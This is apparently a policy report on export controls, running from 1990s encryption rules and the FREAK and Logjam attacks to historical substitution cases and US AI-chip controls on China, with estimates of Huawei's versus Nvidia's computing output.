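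Under the rules of January 2000, a company could export a mass-market product with keys of any length to all but seven countries after a single technical review. A programmer who posted open-source encryption code only had to notify the Commerce Department. Products for protecting large communications networks stayed under tighter control, as did many sales to foreign governments. Diffie and Landau regard these rules as a clever compromise, because national communications systems were the NSA's main targets. Another reason they give for the change is that the armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and companies would not build good security into it if that meant they couldn't export it.

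### The cost at home

American law never limited encryption inside the United States, but the export rules limited it in practice. The browser Netscape offered online had export-strength encryption because foreigners could download it, while the version in shops had much stronger encryption. Downloading was so much easier that most Americans ended up with the weaker version. Microsoft planned to ship one version of Windows NT worldwide, with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace if they knew how.

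Some of this weakness remained long after the rules ended. When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, the two computers first agree on which encryption methods to use. In the 1990s, programmers added export-grade methods to the options so that American software could still connect to foreign software. Many servers kept accepting those methods after 2000, when they were no longer legally necessary.

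In March 2015, researchers led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at the French institute INRIA announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between the browser and server changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, the old legal maximum, and a bug made many browsers accept it even though they hadn't asked for it. The attacker could then crack the key and read or alter the traffic. Servers usually kept one such key until their next restart, so cracking it could expose many connections. Researchers cracked the key of the NSA's public website for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

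Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that still accepted these keys. On the day of the announcement, 36.7 percent of encrypted web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted them, a share that later fell to 6.5 percent. The share on that first day was 26.3 percent among all encrypted web servers and 9.6 percent among those of the million most popular sites. Visitors were in danger only if their browser also had the bug, which was present in Safari and Internet Explorer but not in Firefox.

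Later that year, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack, called Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It exploits Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret over an open line. Each chooses a secret number $a$ and sends the other $g^a \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing $g^a$ by a large prime $p$. An eavesdropper must work backwards from this remainder to $a$, which is impractical if $p is big enough. The export version used primes of only 512 bits. Most of the computation needed to break a connection depends only on $p$, and most servers used the same few primes. After one long calculation for the most common prime, the team could attack 80 percent of the servers that still accepted the export version. About 8 percent of the million most popular sites accepted it.

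These figures count servers that were open to attack, not people who were attacked. Programmers are also partly to blame, along with the export rules, because they left old options in place for 15 years. Old software would have had weak spots even without the controls. The Logjam team estimated that a government could break the most common 1,024-bit prime, which no export rule had required, and listen in on 18 percent of the top million encrypted sites. But the 512-bit modes existed only because of the controls, and they were weak enough for a university team to break.

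### Controlling information and controlling goods

A European company that wanted to replace an American star tracker had to design its own and then build one for every satellite. A program, once written, can be copied for almost nothing, and each copy works exactly as well as the original. One disc carried abroad can supply everyone there, and a customs officer can't tell it from any other disc. Algorithms are even harder to contain because people can carry them across borders by memorizing them. Encryption hardware doesn't have these properties, and the National Research Council thought governments could control it about as well as conventional weapons.

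The encryption controls worked as well as they did because most people want a program that works with their other software and comes from a company that will fix it. Such companies have offices, reputations and export licenses to lose, so a government can put pressure on them even when it cannot stop people from copying the software. Open-source software weakened that pressure. When volunteers in many countries write a program together, there may be no company to license, and if an open-source operating system leaves the United States without encryption, foreign programmers can easily add it.

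Controls on information can also be harder to undo. Once the United States relaxed its satellite rules, a manufacturer could put an American part in its next satellite. But relaxing the encryption rules in 2000 did not change the software people had already installed, or stop programmers from copying the export-grade options into new versions.

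## How often do denied countries succeed in building a substitute?

A country that loses access to a technology often builds a substitute, but the substitute tends to arrive late, perform worse or depend on other foreign parts. Nobody knows how often countries fail, because those that gave up or never tried left little for historians to write about. Computers, centrifuges and industrial chemicals, unlike encryption software, have to be manufactured, and a government that knows exactly what it wants may still be unable to make it well.

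### The selection problem

Suppose a government refuses to sell a machine to ten countries. Three build their own, and seven wait or do without. If newspapers cover only the three, a writer collecting examples twenty years later will find three successes and no failures, although the true success rate was three in ten.

Research on nuclear weapons offers the best evidence that this kind of bias matters. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that leaders consider the likely sanctions before they start a weapons program. Countries that depend heavily on the United States for trade and protection mostly don't start one. Since the late 1970s, only isolated regimes, which had the least to lose, have gone ahead and incurred sanctions. Sanctions therefore have a poor record once imposed, even though the threat of them may have prevented other programs. Nooruddin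 (2001), studying sanctions in general, jointly estimated whether a government imposes sanctions and whether they succeed, and found that unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely also made them less likely to work.

Both studies are about sanctions, so their results apply to export controls only by analogy. Success rates also depend on which items and countries governments choose to control. Governments prefer to control items that the target can't easily get elsewhere, as BIS did when it trimmed its 2007 list, which makes substitution look harder than it is for technology in general. But they also aim controls at countries with enough industry to make military use of the item, and those countries are the best placed to copy it.

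A target may not build a substitute because it didn't want the item very much, so the lack of a substitute doesn't show that the denial worked, either. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Montgomery thinks weak motivation helped keep the nuclear weapons programs of Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany at the exploratory stage.

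The five cases below are all well known, so they are better evidence of how substitution happens than of how often.

| Target | What it couldn't freely buy | What it did | How long it took | How good the result was | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bloc | Western computers | Copied IBM's System/360 | About 5 years from the announcement, 8 from IBM's launch | Behind Western and Japanese machines | Soviet computer design, including some of the new models |
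| India | Cray supercomputers | Linked many imported processors | About 3 years | Slower in use than its rating | No national program before the delays |
| Various states | Uranium centrifuges | Built simple designs, or bought plans and parts secretly | 2 years on average for simple designs, 6 for Pakistan's | Good enough for weapons material | Varied |
| China | Intel processors for four centers | Used a Chinese processor | About 1 year after the refusal | Fastest in the world on the standard test, with weak memory | An earlier version, running since 2011 |
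| South Korea | Three Japanese chemicals, under bulk licenses | Bought elsewhere and made more at home | Months for imports, 14 months for Samsung to report using a Korean product | Good enough for part of Samsung's production | Imports from China, Taiwan and the United States |

### Soviet computers and the IBM copy

In the 1960s the Soviet Union was struggling to mass-produce computers, and foreign models were far better. CoCom, the West's embargo committee, limited what the Soviets could buy. According to a thesis by Cappiello, the Soviet leadership planned in 1967 to get the industry going partly by importing foreign computers. It also announced its own new series, Ryad. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project in 1969, and around then the planners apparently decided to copy IBM.

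IBM's System/360, launched in 1964, was a family of compatible machines, so a program written for one model could run on others. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) explains that this made it tempting to clone, because anyone who reproduced the hardware accurately could also use the software that IBM's customers were already running. Plans and pieces of hardware reached Moscow secretly, and the first copies came out in 1972, according to TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing*. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in a computing journal, judged the cloned series backward by Western and Japanese standards, though of considerable economic and political importance.

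The embargo only partly explains the copying. A CIA study concluded that work on some Ryad models must have begun before the decision to follow IBM. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, Soviet engineers had praised System/360 in a planning report in 1966. The plan called for 35,000 Ryad machines across the Warsaw Pact by 1980. Importing that many would have cost a great deal of foreign currency, so the Soviets might well have copied IBM even if the West had been willing to sell.

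They also needed Western equipment to make the copies, because reproducing the industry behind the computers was much harder than copying the computers themselves. In the early 1970s the CIA reported that the United States, France, Britain and Japan had supplied machinery for key Ryad components, and that the Soviet Union had obtained much of its equipment for making integrated circuits despite CoCom's rules. The CIA expected further Western help to be critical to how fast the Soviet Union could mass-produce reliable machines. Moscow dropped its plan to phase out the Minsk-32, an obsolete earlier computer, and scheduled output of up to 900 a year, which suggests that Ryad computers were not arriving fast enough.

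### India's PARAM

In the 1980s India tried to buy a Cray X-MP, an American supercomputer, for weather forecasting. *Supercomputing in India*, from the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), describes the sale as denied, while a document from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, mentions only delays. The Indian government set up C-DAC in response. The denial may have been partial. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reports that Washington had blocked the use of Cray machines in space and nuclear research. It also describes the company as re-entering the Indian market, so Cray had presumably been there before.

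C-DAC had three years and 300 million rupees to build a machine with a peak speed of one gigaflop, or a billion calculations a second. A Cray of that period used a few very fast processors. C-DAC instead linked many cheap ones, each working on part of the problem, and delivered the PARAM 8000 in mid-1991. Its processors were transputers from the British company Inmos. According to EncycloReader, it needed 256 of them to reach a theoretical peak of one gigaflop, and its sustained speed was lower. Scientists would also have had to rewrite their Cray programs to divide the work among the processors.

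Developing PARAM cost 370 million rupees and took 300 person-years, while an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993). PARAM was poor value as a replacement for a single machine, but C-DAC went on to sell 30 of them, and about a dozen Indian institutions, including nuclear and defense laboratories, began assembling their own supercomputers.

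Of the five cases, this one has the best evidence that the restriction caused the response. The program began after the trouble over the Cray, and the UNIDO document names the delays as a major motive, along with confidence in Indian engineers. But India's substitute still used foreign chips. If Britain had also refused to sell transputers, C-DAC would have needed another supplier, and three years would probably not have been enough to develop a processor from scratch.

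### Centrifuges and the argument over supply controls

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outward, leaving the gas near the center richer in the lighter atoms that bombs and many reactors need. The United States has tried to keep the technology from spreading since at least 1954, when American occupation authorities in West Germany stopped a German firm from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive.

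In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that export controls can no longer stop a determined state from building centrifuges. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and hasn't needed to change, while ordinary engineering has improved almost everywhere. Kemp examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and found that nearly any state could now build one without foreign help or controlled materials. Secret studies by the American and British governments had reached similar conclusions. Kemp writes that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges using "only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). He therefore wants governments to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as fear of their neighbors.

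Montgomery takes almost the opposite view of what controls and smuggling did to real programs. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment work, stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Its rotor had several sections joined by flexible bellows and had to spin past the speeds at which it naturally vibrated. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler machine to pursue the Urenco design. By Kemp's own estimate, the Pakistani design took six years, compared with an average of two for simple designs that countries developed themselves.

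Khan's customers had the same difficulties, and because they all used the same parts, intelligence agencies could follow the shipments. In 2003 they traced a cargo of parts from the factory and intercepted the ship carrying it to Libya. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation. That is hard to accept in the case of Pakistan, which did get the bomb. North Korea also fits this conclusion poorly, since it took one of Khan's better designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, although its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium.

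Kemp and Montgomery differ less on the facts than in their conclusions. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that Libya, and possibly Iraq, had failed because of their own political and bureaucratic institutions, and that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. Montgomery likewise thinks export controls do the most harm to a program that can't manufacture its own parts. So controls seem to work mainly on badly run programs, and the two disagree about how many future programs will be badly run. Kemp's two-year average can't settle this, because it presumably covers only countries that started a program and completed a design.

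Controls can also change how a state gets the technology. The Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?* summarizes Daniel Salisbury's argument that they encourage states to produce at home, improve their smuggling and turn to less scrupulous suppliers. Smuggling may expose a state's program to other governments, as it did Libya's. Home production is more dangerous for them because centrifuge plants are very hard to detect.

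### TaihuLight

In 2015 the United States barred Intel from selling its Xeon processors to four Chinese supercomputing centers because, it said, China was using its Tianhe-2 supercomputer for work on nuclear explosives (Slashdot, *China Builds World's Fastest Supercomputer Without U.S. Chips*). In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500 world ranking at 93 petaflops. It replaced the Intel-based Tianhe-2, which had led the previous six lists. TOP500 (2016) reported that TaihuLight used only processors designed and made in China.

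Most of the work on TaihuLight's processor must have come before the refusal, because a year is too short to design such a chip. The case therefore supports critics of the refusal less than it first appears to. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* notes that the same organization had built an earlier supercomputer, BlueLight, in 2011. BlueLight's ShenWei processor was already the third generation and reached about 140 gigaflops. Its successor in TaihuLight reached about 3,060 gigaflops, a 22-fold improvement.

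China's later plans are better evidence of a response to the refusal than TaihuLight itself. In September 2016, Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps run the ranking, listed what had followed the American decision (Dongarra, 2016). Tianhe-2's upgrade, expected in 2017, would use Chinese processors, and a planned machine about ten times faster than TaihuLight would contain no US chips. He described the new attitude as "Anything but from the US". However, these were only plans, and China already wanted its own chips.

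TaihuLight's first place also flattered its processor. Each quarter of the chip could perform 765 billion calculations a second but read only 34 billion bytes from memory in that time, according to Rupp (2016). A number in scientific work usually takes up eight bytes, so to stay busy the chip had to perform about

$$\frac{765}{34/8} = 180$$

calculations for each number it read. The ranking's test uses the same numbers over and over, so slow memory hardly matters. In programs that constantly need new data, much of the chip would sit idle.

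### Japan's controls on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate license for each contract to sell three chemicals to South Korean chipmakers. Until then, one license could cover many shipments. The chemicals were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresist, a light-sensitive coating for printing circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic. Japan said South Korea had been careless about re-exports, but the press mostly saw the move as retaliation for South Korean court rulings on wartime forced labor.

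*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) compared Japan's sales of these chemicals to South Korea with its sales of similar products and its sales to other countries. The table's last column comes from Asia Business Daily, which looked at the trade after a year.

| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2018 | Estimated effect on Japanese exports to South Korea, third quarter of 2019 | Change in Japan's share after a year |
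|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | 97% fall | Down 33 points |
| Photoresist | 88% | No clear effect | Down 6 points |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | No clear effect | Still above 90% |

The two polyimide figures can't both describe the same product. Customs categories are much broader than the controls, and Makioka and Zhang's category evidently includes many polymers that Japan didn't restrict. The photoresist category is also too broad. Japan restricted mainly the type for extreme-ultraviolet printing, which is used to make the most advanced chips. The restricted products made up less than 1 percent of the category by quantity, so a complete halt in that trade might barely change the total. *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (Shilov, 2019) reports that in December 2019 Japan also brought back three-year bulk licenses for some photoresist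 sales.

Japan's export controls clearly reduced its hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea, which were still depressed in 2021. Yet South Korea's total imports of the chemical hardly changed, because sellers in the United States and Taiwan replaced the lost supply. Some of this trade may have circumvented the controls. In an earlier summary, Makioka and Zhang noted that Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States had risen, and suggested that some might have been re-exported to South Korea.

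South Korea also promised 7.8 trillion won, about $6 billion, over seven years for domestic production of 100 strategic products. In January 2020 the government announced that the Korean company Soulbrain could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking, and by September Samsung was using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production. Japanese suppliers adapted too. The Korean subsidiaries of four of them sold 56 percent more in 2019–21 than in 2016–18, while the parent companies' sales fell every year from 2019. Makioka and Zhang call these figures only suggestive because there were too few companies for a statistical analysis.

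Samsung bought advanced photoresist from a supplier in Belgium, outside Japan's licensing system. South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose about tenfold in value, mostly because the price per kilogram rose, as one would expect if buyers had switched to the expensive restricted type. But the supplier was a joint venture between a Belgian research center and JSR, one of the Japanese companies that dominate the business, so Samsung's new source still depended partly on a Japanese company.

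### What went with success

How quickly a country succeeded seems to have depended most on whether it could buy from other suppliers. India and South Korea both had useful results within about three years, and both could buy what they couldn't make. The Soviet Union took longer, even though several CoCom members were supplying it with machinery. China didn't need another supplier in 2016 because it had started developing its own processor long before.

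Countries are also more likely to succeed when the technology is simple and stays the same. A 1960s centrifuge built today still enriches uranium, but the Soviet Union spent years copying a 1964 computer and found that Western and Japanese companies had moved on to newer ones. Kemp's argument may therefore apply less well to advanced chips, which improve every few years. Knowledge of a design also helps less without experience in manufacturing it. The Soviet engineers knew exactly what they were copying, and Khan's customers had plans, but neither group had that experience.

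State money is a poor predictor of success here because every target had it, including those that did badly. A large home market may have helped Soulbrain, which could expect to sell to some of the world's biggest chipmakers, but the Soviet bloc had a large market too, and its planners still couldn't get enough good machines. Having a customer that will reject a bad product may matter more, though five cases are far too few to show it.

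With five conditions and only five cases, almost any explanation can be made to fit. The selection problem also affects this comparison, because every row of the table includes at least one target that built or found an alternative. A better sample would include countries that asked for a Cray supercomputer and went without, or chemical buyers that closed a production line, but such cases are much harder to find.

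No study seems to have tracked every case on a full list of technology denials to see whether the target found a substitute. Kemp's study comes closest for a single technology. Liu and colleagues' study of the 2007 rule covers many products but only Chinese firms, and the extra patents it found don't show how many of those firms ended up with a product as good as the American one.

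## Did chip controls speed up China's own chip industry?

US chip controls have probably helped Chinese foundries, memory makers and toolmakers grow faster, by bringing them customers and state money sooner than they would otherwise have had them. But the controls have also kept Chinese chipmakers from buying the best machines and memory, so the AI chips made by Huawei, China's leading producer, are slower and scarcer than they would be with foreign help. In 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

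### Four years of changing rules

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, said the United States no longer aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of China in key technologies. It now aimed to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The first broad controls followed three weeks later.

| Date | What the US government did |
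|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips |
| October 17, 2023 | Widened the limits to cover the slightly weaker chips Nvidia had been selling to China |
| December 2, 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organizations to the Entity List |
| April 2025 | Required licenses for Nvidia's H20, in effect banning it |
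| Summer 2025 | Agreed to allow H20 sales in return for a share of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Began considering sales of the much faster H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese rental of US chips abroad and tightened Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories |

Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. The ban cost the company $5.5 billion, according to ITIF (2025), a think tank that opposed the ban. The Trump administration then changed course and let approved Chinese customers buy some chips under revenue-sharing deals, which The Cipher Brief interprets as a way to keep some leverage over China. The H200 was a bigger concession because it does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20.

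The newsletter AI Central argues that Chinese planners learned from each reversal that Washington could revoke or restore access to American chips at any time. If so, loosening a control may not undo its effects. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 this year still has a reason to invest in Huawei's chips if it expects to lose access next year.

### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply the data. Engineers first design the logic with specialized software, mostly from American companies. The US government stopped sales of this software to China in May 2025 and allowed them again in July.

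A factory, or foundry, then prints the design onto a silicon wafer by shining light through a patterned mask, a step called lithography. The most advanced foundries print with extreme-ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes and that China can't buy. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has older machines, so it must print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, according to the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a process from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC that fits about 224 million. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

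Every wafer has some defects, and the share of dies that work is the yield. In the simplest model it is

$$Y = e^{-DA},$$

where $A$ is the area of a die and $D$ is the average number of defects per unit of area. Large dies suffer most because each one has more room for a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70 percent for a phone chip of 137 square millimeters would yield only 12 percent for a die of 800. This is probably why Huawei shrank the two logic dies in its main AI chip from about 665 square millimeters each to about 400 for the 2026 model. At the defect rate in the example, the change would double the yield, from about 18 percent to 35 percent.

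SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei AI chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware.

HBM is the scarcest part. It is a stack of ordinary memory dies, and nearly all of it comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the last few months of 2024, before the US restrictions took effect. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce its own. No Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with HBM under its own brand but hasn't named the manufacturer.

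Finally, a packaging company joins the logic and memory chips on a very densely wired base. China is relatively strong at this step because foreign chip companies have sent packaging work there for decades.

### What China can produce

Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimates of Chinese chip output. It uses Huawei to represent the industry and converts each year's production into the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip) that could do the same amount of arithmetic.

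| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Output in 2028, in H100 equivalents, if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | about 1 million | nearly 100 million |

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, though its memory is about as fast. A Chinese company with a license to buy an H200 gets a chip roughly twice as fast at arithmetic as the best domestic one. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

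Much of Huawei's growth up to 2025 came from getting around the controls. It stockpiled more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC this way, according to The Decoder, and it used Korean memory. Chip counts from those years are therefore a poor measure of what Chinese factories can do. SMIC's capacity may no longer be the main limit on Huawei's output. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month to 80,000 in 2027, and estimated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of those wafers to make millions of dies a month.

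Memory is the tighter limit. About half of the 1.5 million chips in the 2026 estimate use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. Roughly a third depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Downing's report suggests that even 240,000 may be too high.

Epoch AI also splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei without foreign HBM into two factors. One is how much more usable HBM Nvidia has, and the other is how much more computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of it:

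$$\text{2026: } 73 \times 2.7 \approx 200, \qquad \text{2028: } 11 \times 9 \approx 100.$$

China's memory makers should therefore catch up quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving so fast that the total gap only halves. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, its 2028 output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's 2030 output would be 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output.

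These figures depend on guesses about smuggling, yields and Huawei's share of Chinese memory. They also compare the chips' rated arithmetic speed, which can differ from their speed in use. By memory speed, which limits many inference tasks, Huawei's output would be somewhat higher, at 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. Other Chinese designers add to the total. Cambricon, for example, aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026. But Tom's Hardware notes that Cambricon competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and also needs large amounts of HBM, so its chips partly replace Huawei's.

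Huawei may also improve faster than expected. In September 2026 it moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. An earlier launch would narrow the performance gap for a while, but Huawei would still need HBM for every chip.

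### Customers, money and Beijing's own plans

The best argument for acceleration is that the controls removed the Chinese industry's strongest competitor. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero". Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. In August analysts forecast that domestic chips would supply 90 percent of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them, so evidently not all of them switched by choice.

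Some of that demand comes from the Chinese government, however. By 2026 it was pushing companies toward domestic suppliers while Washington was licensing H200 sales. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat to both geopolitics and the drive for self-reliance. Chinese officials had wanted a domestic industry for years, so they might have discouraged American chips even without US controls. But telling companies to avoid the best chips puts them at a disadvantage, and that policy is much easier to defend when Washington has already banned those chips once.

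State funding also predates the controls. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad US rule, and added a second in 2019. The third, which began in May 2024 with $47.5 billion, is about as large as the first two combined. AI Central reports that it directed investment toward SMIC and Chinese equipment makers. The third fund's size is consistent with the controls having sped up China's efforts, but the second fund was also larger than the first, so part of the increase may simply continue an earlier trend.

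CXMT's success is even harder to attribute to the controls. Chinese memory makers had a record year in 2026, but this was during a worldwide shortage that SemiAnalysis calls a "once-in-four-decades shortage". CXMT would have sold a lot of ordinary memory under any export rules. The controls better explain its move into HBM, because Huawei could no longer legally buy HBM from South Korea.

Huawei's case shows how the same rule can help one Chinese company and hurt another. ITIF points out that TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in 2019. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still be a TSMC customer and have denser chips and Korean memory, and SMIC would have lost its most important reason to develop an advanced process. Huawei might also have sold fewer AI chips, because its customers could have bought Nvidia's.

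The controls have also changed what Chinese engineers work on. Since SMIC can't print much smaller transistors, Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Most of the machines for bonding the layers are outside US export controls, and Epoch AI thinks this influenced Huawei's choice. Besi, a Dutch company that makes such machines, got about 27 percent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. In March 2026 the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonding machine.

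Huawei reports that the first phone chip made with LogicFolding fits 54 percent more transistors into the same area. However, AI chips are larger and hotter, and the first Ascend with stacked logic is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack more advanced dies. LogicFolding is a clear case of designing around a control, but so far it looks like a slower route to stacked AI chips than Nvidia's.

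### What the firm-level studies found

Economists have compared companies before and after BIS added them, or their customers, to its lists. The studies mostly find that Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods gain while the listed companies suffer. This is indirect evidence about AI chips, because most of the studies cover many industries and much of their data comes from before October 2022.

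Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimated the effects of listing from 2012 to 2024 financial records, using the fact that BIS listed firms at different times. Listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58 percent, its employment by 33 percent and its assets by 36 percent. It had no significant effect on the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a firm can pay its debts, so listed firms generally shrank but survived. The data can't show whether firms moved business to new, unlisted affiliates. If many did, the true losses are smaller.

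*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), matched 182 listed firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing also reduced both the number of patent applications and their quality, measured partly by citations. The entire decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, which suggests that losing research partners mattered more than losing parts. Firms that already had many patents suffered less. Huawei is such a firm, so the average result probably overstates the damage to its research.

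The evidence on research spending is mixed. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, a 2024 journal article, reports that listing raised firms' R&D intensity by 16.58 percent in the following year, partly through government subsidies, but had little or negative effect on what they invented. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched firms over 2015–22 and found no increase in either spending or intensity. The evidence is hard to interpret partly because R&D intensity usually means spending divided by revenue, so it can rise simply because revenue falls. A firm that lost 58 percent of its revenue and halved its research budget would show a 19 percent increase in R&D intensity.

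The results for patents also conflict. Albertson and colleagues cite several papers that found listing increased patenting or other measures of innovation. The studies' different choices of comparison firms may explain some of the conflict, because BIS tends to list technologically ambitious companies, which might have filed more patents anyway.

The studies agree more about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones. This fits the much larger rise among Chinese suppliers after the 2007 rule. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies took on new Chinese suppliers and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. But a count of suppliers doesn't show whether the new parts are as good as the ones they replaced.

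Listed firms also bought more from companies outside the United States, especially in allied countries. For several years ASML sold chipmaking machines to Chinese firms that could no longer buy American ones, until the Dutch government restricted some of those sales too. Such purchases may not make up for the lost American supplies. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese firms' imports of the controlled goods from all countries combined fell by 55.4 percent after the 2007 rule.

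The New York Fed study gives the best evidence on American suppliers. It follows firms for three years before and after a Chinese customer is first put on an export control list, and compares them with exporters of similar size in the same industry. In the 20 days after the announcement, the suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5 percent relative to the market, or $857 million per company. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and employment by 6.6 percent. They also dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list, probably because they feared those companies would resell to listed ones. Chinese toolmakers could therefore win orders even from firms that were still allowed to buy from American suppliers.

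However, American suppliers' capital spending didn't fall significantly, and CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports no effect on innovation at about thirty chip companies. The lost revenue has not visibly slowed American chip technology, though damage to research could take longer to appear.

### China's mineral controls

China has also retaliated with export controls. On December 3, 2024, a day after the US restricted HBM, China's Ministry of Commerce banned exports of gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States (Caixin Global, 2024). Companies use gallium and germanium in some chips and military equipment, and China had required licenses to export them since August 2023. The timing makes it very likely that the ban was a response to the US rule.

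*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors. Gallium, one of those materials, can't give Huawei better memory, but by threatening to withhold it, China can make the next American chip control more damaging to the United States. According to the Asia Society, this has turned export controls into a contest of leverage that could do lasting harm to commercial supply chains and the defense industry.

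Chinese export controls can cause substitution too. In 2010 China cut its export quotas for rare earths, and Alfaro and coauthors found that the cuts encouraged new supply and innovation among users elsewhere in the world. Yet China still dominates rare-earth refining, and fifteen years of adaptation did not end other countries' dependence on it, perhaps because Chinese minerals were cheap again once the shortage passed. Chinese buyers could similarly stay dependent on American chips if Washington allowed free and reliable sales, which is roughly what Nvidia has argued.

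### Two scenarios for 2030

In December 2026 *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimated the effects of looser and tighter policies. It compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including chips they rent abroad. The gaps it finds between the two countries are therefore much smaller than Epoch AI's, which compare one year's production at Huawei and Nvidia.

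Under the transactional policy, the United States makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, it stops smuggling and unauthorized rental and withdraws the H200 licenses. Each number below is how many times more computing power the United States would have.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
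|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

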